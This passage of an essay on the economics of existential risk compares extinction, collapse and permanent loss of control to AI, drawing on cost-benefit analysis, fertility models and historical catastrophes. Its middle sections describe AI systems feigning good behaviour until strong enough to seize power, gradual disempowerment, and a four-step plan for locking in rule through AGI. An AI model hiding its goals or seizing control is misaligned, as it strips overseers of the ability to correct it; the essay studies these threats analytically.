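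Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend acting on this. The figure assumes that the Barro-Becker model holds forever, but they say new technology, perhaps including cloning or uploaded minds, could change how people reproduce. The wealth has to go to the people the nets save, because otherwise their families could not afford the usual number of children. It must also come from money that someone would otherwise have consumed, since moving existing investment adds no capital. They call the programme unconventional and perhaps politically impractical.

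The figure of 10^24 future lives also fits poorly with a model in which the population never reaches a limit. At 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than today, that many births would take 10 million billion years, hundreds of thousands of times the present age of the universe. The estimate only makes sense if humanity spreads through space and becomes enormously larger. But a civilisation that grows that much is also the most likely to run into limits on energy and matter. If it did, its size would depend on those limits, and saving a life with a bed net today would make no difference to it.

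### Do policymakers spend well across risks?

The ratio can rank risks on its own only if the last dollar policymakers spend on each risk saves the same number of present lives. This can hold even if they spend too little overall. If governments neglected every risk equally, λ would be higher but still the same for each risk, so the ranking would not change. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

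The ranking changes if one risk is more neglected than the other. The value of a dollar is the number of present lives it saves multiplied by the long-term value ratio. If extinction and nuclear war both have a ratio of 1, but the last dollar spent on preventing extinction saves ten times as many present lives as the last dollar spent on preventing nuclear war, then preventing extinction is ten times as cost-effective. Even a ratio of 2.4 for nuclear war, the highest in the Barro-Becker calibration, would make up for only a small part of that difference.

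In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh gives several reasons to expect extinction risk to be neglected. Future people cannot vote or bargain. When one country reduces the risk, all the others benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Companies earn more from powerful new technology than from defences against it.

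Alexandrie and Eden already assume that policymakers ignore future people, so the first reason doesn't count against their argument. The other two could weaken it, but they apply to lesser catastrophes as well. Leigh himself points out that governments had warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, and that many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID arrived. Those warnings concerned living voters, so governments neglect lesser catastrophes too.

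AI may be an especially neglected risk. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which it is worth spending 1% of output each year to reduce existential risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. Globally, that would be about a trillion dollars a year, far more than anyone spends. If Jones is roughly right, an extra dollar spent on reducing AI risk probably saves more present lives than one spent in many better-funded areas, and comparing ratios alone would undervalue that spending.

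The set-up also leaves out how risks and budgets interact. Alexandrie and Eden mention that policymakers might respond to a philanthropist's donations by cutting their own spending on the same risk. Their formula adds up the risks as if at most one catastrophe could happen. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot decide which to prevent by judging each in isolation. Preventing all of them may not be worth the cost, even if preventing each one would be on its own.

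None of this affects the argument that permanent losses matter more than temporary ones. But anyone choosing between programmes also has to estimate how many present lives each would save per dollar, which the ratio was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Spending that reduces several risks at once

The derivation treats pandemics that kill 5%, 35% and 100% of people as three events with separate budgets. In practice, better disease surveillance makes all three less likely. A donor cannot buy protection against the 35% pandemic alone, so no donor can invest at its high ratio.

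The framework can still work if we apply it to programmes instead of events. Policymakers would then divide their budget so that the last dollar spent on each programme saves the same number of present lives. A programme's ratio is the average of the ratios of the catastrophes it prevents, weighted by how many present lives it saves from each.

In an example with invented numbers, small catastrophes have a ratio of 0.5, those that kill about 35% of people have a ratio of 2.3, and extinction has a ratio of 1. Of the present lives that general pandemic preparedness saves, 60% might be saved from small catastrophes, 30% from the middle group and 10% from extinction. The programme's ratio is then 0.30 + 0.69 + 0.10, or 1.09. A programme designed for the worst pathogens might have shares of 30%, 20% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.11. The two programmes have almost equal ratios, even though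 the highest ratio for a type of event is more than four times the lowest.

Small catastrophes are more common and have a low ratio in the Barro-Becker calibration. Programmes against extinction also prevent them, so they lower the average for those programmes as well as for programmes against other catastrophes. Their low ratio therefore does not restore extinction to first place.

Whether the population recovers still determines how programmes score. If it always returned to trend and the future were long, every catastrophe except extinction would score close to zero. General preparedness would then have a ratio of about 0.1, and the programme for the worst pathogens 0.5. If the catastrophes were all-factor shocks with no recovery, each would score 1, so both programmes would average exactly 1.

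### How long the fertility models would have to hold

A ratio near 1 requires the population to stay below trend for most of humanity's future, so a few centuries of low fertility are not enough. If humanity lasted another million years, even a catastrophe whose population gap took 10,000 years to close would have a ratio of only 0.005.

No model of today's families is likely to describe people over such periods. If children tend to have families about as large as their parents' were, a small group with high fertility could restore the population on its own. If the group made up 1% of survivors and grew by 1% a year, it would match the original number of survivors after about 460 years, whatever everyone else did.

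Alexandrie and Eden also cite opposing work by Arenberg and colleagues, which finds that population growth is not guaranteed to last even if family size passes from parents to children. Even the group with the highest fertility may have too few children to replace itself, and groups with large families have historically tended towards smaller ones. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Longtermism and Population*, warn that world population may fall quickly once its projected decline begins. Low fertility is a reasonable forecast for a century or two, but present trends are a poor guide to the next 10,000 years.

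If humanity's future were short, the models would need to hold for less time. With a 1% risk of extinction each century from other causes, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average and have a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000. About 63% of expected future lives would then fall within the first 10,000 years. A catastrophe that kept the population below trend for that long would have a ratio of about 0.63, even if the gap then closed. Alexandrie and Eden say their challenge is strongest if this background risk is high or fertility stays low.

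The case is weakest if humanity has a chance of a vast Malthusian future, in which resources limit the population. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge in a footnote that such futures could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the population never recovers from losing half its members, and a 10% chance of a Malthusian future that has 1,000 times as many people and in which the population recovers fully. Almost all expected lives are then in the Malthusian future. Per present life saved, preventing the catastrophe is 0.9/(0.9 + 100), or about 0.009, times as valuable as preventing extinction, so preventing extinction is over 100 times as valuable.

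## The case for preventing permanent loss of control first

An AI that defeated humanity would probably remain active afterwards, whether or not it let people live. It could keep factories and power stations running and eventually send spacecraft to other stars. People who put preventing permanent loss of control first therefore think the most important question about AI is who or what will control the future. Humanity could survive a takeover, even comfortably, and still lose nearly all of that future.

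This case rests on a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2023 between dying and having a bad future. He thought people might survive an AI takeover and the result might not even be terrible, though he expected it to be bad on average. His estimates at the time implied that most people would die in only about half of takeovers.

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson suggests reasons more people now share this concern. AI systems understand what people want better than many researchers expected, which makes a takeover by AI with completely alien goals seem less likely. Progress has also been fast but continuous, which gives some people time to plan how to use powerful AI for their own ends but may not give governments time to respond. She also suspects social causes, such as the wish to work with allies who find extreme concentration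 of power a more plausible danger than extinction.

William MacAskill replied under Hutchinson's post that AI would settle space in almost every future in which it disempowers humanity. He sees a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars, but a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change how good its future is. He also surveyed 16 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential security. They ranked concentration of human power through AI first among nine priorities, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. A poll of insiders is also weak evidence about the risks themselves.

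MacAskill makes his main argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People often put extinction first because they think the effects of everything else will fade over thousands of years. But if we cannot predict which civilisations will be better than others, we have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover either, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks a takeover would ruin the far future must believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no good reason to make that judgement but refuse to compare, for example, a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. The case for preventing permanent loss of control therefore covers rule by a small group of people who control AI as well as rule by AI.

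MacAskill also thinks extinction would be less bad than it seems. He gives another species on Earth more than a 50% chance of rebuilding civilisation and, if none does, gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of the cosmos. If these replacements were as good as humanity, extinction would destroy only about a quarter of the future's value (0.5 × 0.5), or 45% if the chance of another species rebuilding were only 10%. An AI that spread through space could keep out both aliens and any new species from Earth.

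### How people could lose control

In a sudden takeover, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend might behave well until they were strong enough to win, then seize power before anyone could organise resistance. Most work on AI risk has addressed this scenario.

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI systems did most of the work, that income would by default stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

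Governments have similar reasons to look after their citizens. They need people to pay taxes, and they need soldiers and police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their populations. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the country with machines would depend on its citizens even less. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because those that destroyed their own followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves.

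Protecting people in one area might weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People avoid poverty, but they now rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford necessities. Companies and countries might foresee this and still be unable to stop it, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not.

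The argument is mostly theoretical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. A war, a financial crisis or a political backlash could interrupt that progress. People also tend to notice when they lose their jobs, and they would still have votes for a long time. Oil states are an imperfect comparison too, since they have always needed human soldiers.

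So people could still reverse a gradual decline for much of its course. This would become far harder once machines did the work of soldiers and police, because a government could then ignore both its voters and its officers.

### How long the loss would have to last

Suppose people living under AI rule have a 1% chance of regaining control each century. On average, they would wait 100 centuries, or 10,000 years. That is longer than recorded history, but only 1% of a million-year future.

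More generally, if p is the chance of regaining control per century and the future lasts N centuries, the expected share of the future lost is

L = (1 − e^(−pN)) / (pN)

The formula treats the years under AI rule as worthless and assumes that people recover everything afterwards.

| Chance of regaining control per century | Future of 10,000 years | Future of 1 million years | Future of 1 billion years |
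| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 63% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 63% | 0.1% |

*Expected share of the future lost.*

For a takeover to take away half of a million-year future, the chance of regaining control would have to be about 1 in 6,300 per century. Civilisation has lasted only around 50 centuries, so the historical record is too short to establish a chance that low.

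The case for preventing permanent loss of control first doesn't require certainty that the chance of regaining control is very low. Suppose there is a 10% probability that people never regain control, and a 90% probability that they have a 1% chance of regaining it each century. The expected loss is then about 11% of a million-year future, nearly all of it from the first possibility. As with collapse, the expected loss depends mostly on the probability of never recovering. The case therefore needs a believable account of how people might never regain control.

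### Which endings AI could remove

Every past dictatorship and conquest has been vulnerable to a handful of threats, and advanced AI might remove most of them.

| How rulers have lost power | Example | How AI might prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler dies | Spain became a democracy after Franco's death in 1975 | AI systems do not age, and technology might stop human rulers from ageing |
| Soldiers turn against the government | Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | Machines replace the soldiers |
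| The population revolts | Iranians brought down the Shah in 1979 | Surveillance detects resistance before it spreads |
| A new generation wants something else | Gorbachev reformed the Soviet system that he grew up in | Rulers choose the values of their successors |
| Foreign armies invade | Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979 | One power controls the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack |
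| New technology shifts the balance of power | Cannon made many castles obsolete | Invention slows as less remains to discover |

MacAskill illustrates several of these changes with Stalin. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained a close imitation of himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies that never died. A later regime might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to support it.

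This is a form of lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, whose work Forethought summarises, say that a feature of society is locked in at a given time if people were notably uncertain about its long-run fate before then, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, would let whoever ruled the world enforce a set of rules indefinitely. The ruler would

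1. train an AGI to understand the rules and to have enforcing them as its goal;
2. give it command of the army and police, or build military and police machines that obey the rules themselves;
3. store exact copies of it in many places, so that no accident or attack could destroy them all; and
4. reload the original from time to time to check whether the versions in use had drifted from their purpose.

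The last step has no equivalent in human government. American judges argue about what James Madison meant in the Constitution, but an AGI government could consult the author of its own constitution directly.

The plan requires alignment, the ability to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A human dictator could not carry out the first step without it. An AI that had escaped human control might have an easier time, since it could copy itself exactly without specifying its goals to anyone. But it would presumably keep learning and try to build more capable successors. Each change could alter its goals, and an old copy might struggle to judge decisions about a world it had never seen. Lock-in by an AI therefore requires it to solve an alignment problem that its makers failed to solve.

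Even if a regime eventually fell, the people it had conquered might not get their power back. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them. The movement had disappeared from Europe by 1350, and the later decline of papal power did not bring it back. An AI government might likewise fall to another AI. If each AI government had a 1% chance of falling per century, and people replaced it only one time in ten, they would have a 0.1% chance per century of regaining control and would wait 100,000 years on average.

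A regime also wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Seventeen such periods would last 1.3 million years. If the regime had a 95% chance of surviving each period, it would have a 42% chance of surviving them all. At 80%, its chance would be only 2%. The regime would therefore need to be very secure in each period, even as the periods doubled in length.

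There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could manage this. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power would need to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. The only route he finds remotely adequate is a single AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, which he thinks is unlikely. Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This seriously weakens claims that control could last forever, but a billion years is still a thousand times longer than the million-year future used above. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, calls his own discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century lock in*.

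Hutchinson worries that the transition to powerful AI would bring unusually rapid technological change, which has often upset the balance of power. MacAskill expects the upheaval to end as civilisation runs out of major things to invent. Both could be right. The danger of lock-in would then be greatest after the upheaval, and whoever rules then might not be the one who first seized power.

MacAskill is far from certain. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction and disempowerment by AI, such as concentration of power among people. His position therefore supports preventing lock-in of any kind more strongly than it supports preventing AI takeover in particular.

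### Regaining control too late

People could also lose most of their future even if they regained control after a few thousand years, because an AI might have claimed most of the resources by then. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The spacecraft could carry an AGI and machines for building an industrial base on arrival. If settled star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely.

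In that case, the calculation above would greatly understate the loss. If people regained control after only 10,000 years, but the AI had already claimed 90% of the resources within reach, they would have lost 90% of what they could have used. The loss from the delay itself would be very small by comparison.

Replying to a commenter, Hutchinson doubted that early settlers would keep their lead, because later spacecraft might overtake them. She acknowledged that a sudden acceleration in technology could change this. If the first craft already travelled at nearly the speed of light, a fleet that left 10,000 years later could never catch them. Sending new orders to distant settlements seems more promising than chasing them. MacAskill imagines that they would build radio telescopes to receive instructions, so people who regained control on Earth might be able to redirect them if the machines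 recognised their authority.

Space settlement is also a reason to doubt that only extinction is permanent. Preventing extinction this century has a vast long-run effect only if humanity eventually becomes much safer, since otherwise it would just die out somewhat later. Ben Millwood pointed out in the same discussion that people often expect space settlement to make humanity safer by spreading civilisation too widely for any one disaster to destroy. But if distance protects humanity from extinction, it might also protect ideas and social structures from being replaced. Millwood grants that someone could still reasonably expect humanity to survive long-term and its political systems to change.

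Irreversible space settlement matters much less to anyone who expects humanity to stay on Earth. For them, the case for preventing permanent loss of control first depends almost entirely on whether an AI could keep power on Earth.

### Could a future run by AI be valuable?

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* counts both extinction and misaligned AI takeover as events that lead to "roughly zero-value futures". But if the AI systems that replaced us had good lives, their future might be worth a great deal.

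Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls AI takeover a catastrophe of replacement. An asteroid could end Earth's chance of filling the cosmos with life, while AI systems that killed everyone could fill it themselves. Barnett agrees that this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but denies that it would carry the moral weight of losing the 10^23 future lives in Bostrom's argument.

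Barnett made a fuller case in an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once, and Barnett suspects it arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds. He also expects AI systems that learn from human writing to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

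He also argues that a future under human control might contain no more good lives than one under AI control, because few humans want to fill the universe with happy beings and most would spend new wealth on themselves and their families.

Christiano is less optimistic about what AI systems would want. He thinks comparing them to corporations is just as accurate as the optimists' comparison to our children, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, pursuing its own version of profit. Barnett answers that such an AI could still be conscious and take satisfaction in reaching its goals, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

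That is possible, but a conscious being can also suffer. Pain is useful for steering behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of workers that felt it. The future of AI systems therefore matters more because they may be conscious, but we still don't know whether that future would be good.

Humanity has a reason to keep control even if it is very uncertain about the value of AI lives. People who keep control can study whether AI systems are conscious, and could later decide to share the future with them or even hand it over. After a permanent takeover, people could not change their minds. If we ignored this difference and had no idea whether AI or people would make better use of the future, the expected long-run loss from a takeover would be zero.

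The strength of that reason depends on who would make the choice. Barnett's doubts about human generosity weaken it, as does MacAskill's warning that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A future under such a ruler could easily be worse than one under a kind AI. The option of changing course would remain only if control stayed with people who could argue about the future and correct their mistakes.

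Some people would reject the comparison because they care about humanity in particular and would not accept an equally happy AI civilisation as a substitute. Barnett considers this a prejudice in favour of our own species. But their view makes the loss easier to establish, since humans would lose their say over the future however well the AI systems lived.

Barnett also doubts that slowing AI down would improve the far future. He argues that it might only postpone a transition to AI control, and that its effects could fade like those of any other policy. This is a fair objection to delay for its own sake. But if lock-in is possible, the values of the first dominant AI systems could last as long as the systems themselves, so using the extra time to improve those values would have a lasting effect. If lock-in is impossible, the effects of a takeover might also fade, and the long-run case for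 preventing one would be much weaker.

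## The case for counting the deaths and losses of the coming decades

Someone could set aside every argument about the far future and still want to prevent AI catastrophes, because people alive today could die in them. If we count only harm to people alive now or born in the next few decades, killing 99% of humanity is almost as bad as killing everyone, whereas Parfit thought killing everyone would be far worse.

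Some people hold this view because they give no weight to creating additional happy lives. Others give those lives weight but doubt there will be very many. A government might adopt it because its citizens will pay to protect themselves and their children, but not to fill the galaxy with people.

### What cost-benefit analysis already supports

Government agencies routinely put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a safer road or a pollution rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is

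1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

If the risk is constant, it is 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would on average kill five in nine Americans, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

The AI figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes permanent dystopias in which people survive. If only half of the AI catastrophes killed 5 billion people, the total would be about 12.5%. On the other hand, the 3% for pandemics leaves out those that would kill billions but let civilisation recover.

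The case for spending depends less on the total risk than on how much of it money can remove. Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value it in three steps:

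1. The reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, out of a population of 330 million.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, which exceeds the cost. Assuming a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

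The 0.1-point reduction is the weak point, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as plausible. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. Their case for pandemic spending is firmer because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. COVID cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five to achieve that reduction.

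Shulman and Thornley think a government that gave full weight to future generations would go much further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. They also think the extra spending would add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further measures overlap with them. Suppose engineered pathogens pose a 1% existential risk, and that safer research and early detection would each halve it. The first measure adopted would cut the risk by half a percentage point, and the second by only a quarter of a point.

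The two policies differ most in how much money goes to helping survivors recover. Refuges where a small group could outlast a catastrophe and rebuild would save few of the people alive today, so they do badly in a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would also spend whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. At $5 a year per American, that is $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

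### Doubts about a vast future

People who give future lives full weight might still reach similar priorities if humanity is unlikely to last long. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which each century of human life has value v and extinction has the same probability r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% per century, this equals the value of only four centuries of human life.

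Suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which includes this century and the expected future after it. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%, because a higher risk also means a shorter future to protect. This is far less than Bostrom's estimates imply, but if 10 billion people live in a century, it is still equivalent to a billion lives.

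In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar corrections to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme that lowers biological risk by 1%. Under their most favourable model, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a 20% background risk of extinction per century and assumes that the programme affects only this century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. Under the two less favourable models, the cost becomes at least $35,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a philanthropist might prefer them. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so they could still find the programme worthwhile.

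Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be anywhere near as large as the Earth could support. He cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If 30 billion more are born, people alive today make up 22% of all present and future lives. A catastrophe that killed half of the people alive today would have a long-term value ratio of at least 0.22, even if it prevented no future births. Extinction would be less than five times as bad per present life lost. These figures hold only if fertility stays low until humanity dies out.

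The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. If humanity is in a time of perils that ends soon, surviving it could secure a very long future. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk in that case, assuming a 20% risk per century until the perils end.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
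| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

*Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in centuries of human life.*

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk inconclusive. Settling Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that it could, because humanity has to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once, and a benign superintelligence might then neutralise the other risks. For AI, this seems more realistic than assuming a constant risk every century.

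Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the period of high risk lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that the risk never falls. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay high. Someone who distrusts decisions based on unlikely but enormous benefits could reasonably be unmoved by this.

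Thorstad models every existential catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value afterwards. He does this partly for simplicity, and invites readers to apply his conclusions to extinction alone. The conclusions don't carry over to a permanent loss of control that people survive. If AI rule lasted for many centuries and made life worse than not existing, the loss could be much larger than in his models.

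### How often large catastrophes have happened

History gives some idea of how many deaths to expect in the coming decades. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and looked for events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. He found 17, of which 11 happened after 1500: six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. The rate since 1500 implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year.

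Steinhardt estimates that events killing at least 10% of humanity occur at a rate of 0.2% a year, based on a curve fitted to the data in which events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. Only two events in about 2,000 years were that deadly, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, both before 1500, so a direct count gives 0.1% a year. The curve also predicts three or four events since 1500 deadlier than the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity, but there were none. It may therefore overestimate how often the very worst events happen.

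The rate of catastrophes may also have fallen. Steinhardt's published version, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, uses a looser threshold of 0.1% killed. It counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. Better food production may have made famines permanently rarer, but the decline in wars seems less likely to last.

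If we take the curve at face value, the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a share s of humanity is

R(s) = 0.0002/s

This gives 2% for s = 0.01 and 0.2% for s = 0.1. To find the expected deaths from events that kill between a share a and a share b, we multiply each possible death toll by its probability density, 0.0002/s², and add up the results:

D = ∫ s × (0.0002/s²) ds = 0.0002 × ln(b/a)

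b/a is 10 both for the range from 1% to 10% killed and for the range from 10% to 100%, so each contributes 0.0002 × 2.3, or about 0.05% of humanity a year. That is around 4 million people at today's population. Someone who counts only present deaths would have as much reason to worry about catastrophes like the 1918 influenza as about ones that kill billions.

We cannot use the curve to estimate how likely extinction is. Setting s to 1 gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, but *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and at 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−40), effectively zero. The curve is wrong at this extreme partly because many causes of death weaken as they kill, as when a pathogen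 runs out of people to infect. Expected deaths in the upper range are therefore probably below 0.05% a year, at least for the kinds of catastrophe in the data.

The data do not cover AI. Steinhardt notes that no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe of this size, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that our long survival offers no similar guarantee against dangers our ancestors never faced. Steinhardt starts with a 5% base rate for losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years and adds 10 percentage points for AI, but that addition is his personal judgement.

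### Lives saved in normal times

In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Grilo argues that even people who care mostly about the far future should often save lives in ordinary years. He assumes that a life matters more when fewer people are left, so if a catastrophe leaves one person in a thousand alive, saving one more does 1,000 times as much for the long run as saving someone today. But catastrophes that severe are very unlikely.

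Let x be the population at the start of a year divided by the population at the end. Grilo assumes that the probability density of x is proportional to x^(−1−α), where a larger α makes severe catastrophes rarer. Multiplying the density by the benefit of saving a life gives

x × x^(−1−α) = x^(−α)

which falls as catastrophes get worse. Grilo derives an α of 0.153 from a forecasting tournament, so the result at x = 1,000 is 35% of its value at x = 1. He also assumes that saving a life costs the same in both situations.

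A commenter named Owen replied that this curve almost rules out extinction by assumption. The worst events may also have different causes from smaller ones, such as a powerful new technology, so we could not use the smaller ones to estimate how likely the worst are. Grilo answered that deaths from war eventually become rarer even faster than his curve predicts. That is relevant to war but provides little reassurance about AI.

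Another commenter, Stan, objected to the mathematics because a density leaves out how wide a range of outcomes is. The range from x = 1,000 to x = 2,000 is 1,000 times as wide as the range from 1 to 2, so its total is about 350 times as large (0.35 × 1,000). On Grilo's assumptions, the ability to save a life in the more severe range is therefore worth more, which reverses his conclusion.

He is still right, more broadly, that we must weigh a catastrophe's size against its probability. Grilo cites estimates that a war's chance of exceeding a given death toll falls with roughly the 1.6th power of that toll. Wars ten times as deadly are then about 40 times as rare, so they account for only about a quarter as many expected deaths.

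### What a faster recovery is worth

If only the coming decades count, a faster recovery matters because it shortens survivors' hardship. Suppose each death takes away 40 years of life, and survivors' lives are at first 20% worse, then improve at a constant rate until they are back to normal. The table gives the losses in billions of years of life, assuming the number of survivors stays constant.

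| Share killed | Loss from deaths | Hardship over a 10-year recovery | Hardship over a 50-year recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.3 | 8.2 | 41 |
| 50% | 166 | 4.2 | 21 |

Recovering in 10 years instead of 50 saves about ten times as much life as the deaths take after the smaller catastrophe, but only a tenth as much after the larger one. Output and living standards would probably fall further after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, but even if survivors' lives were at first 60% worse, the losses over a 50-year recovery would be much smaller than the losses from the deaths. So faster recovery helps most after catastrophes that badly disrupt people's lives but leave nearly everyone alive. For the deadliest catastrophes, prevention would do far more good than faster recovery.

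On this view, eventual recovery matters much less than it did to Parfit or Bostrom. A collapse that took 200 years to recover from would be about as bad as a permanent one, because nearly everyone whose welfare the view counts would be dead by then.

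## How populations regrew before industrialisation

The Black Death, an epidemic of bubonic plague, killed about 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352. It left fields, buildings and tools intact, so it was close to a pure population shock. Most of its victims lived in farming societies with limited land. The Malthusian model predicts recovery in these conditions, because each survivor has more land and can feed more children. Europe's population took until about 1600 to return to its previous size.

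### How cities recovered from the Black Death

The most detailed evidence concerns cities. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *Pandemics and Cities*, matched plague deaths with population figures for 165 cities, which held about 60% of Western Europe's urban population in 1300. On average, these cities regained their earlier size within two centuries. Rearranging the formula for return to level gives the growth rate this implies:

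g = ln(1/(1 − 0.4)) / 200 = 0.511/200 = 0.26% a year

The death rates come from wills, tax rolls, parish registers, tombstones and many other records. The sources give a percentage for 177 of the 274 places with data. For the rest, Jedwab and colleagues converted other evidence, such as the number of clergy who died or a chronicler's description, into a percentage. For example, they counted "high" mortality as 50% and "decimated" as 80%. Their results barely changed when they used only the original percentages.

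They wanted to know whether heavy losses permanently held a city back, so they compared cities with one another:

population growth since 1300 (%) = α + β × death rate (%)

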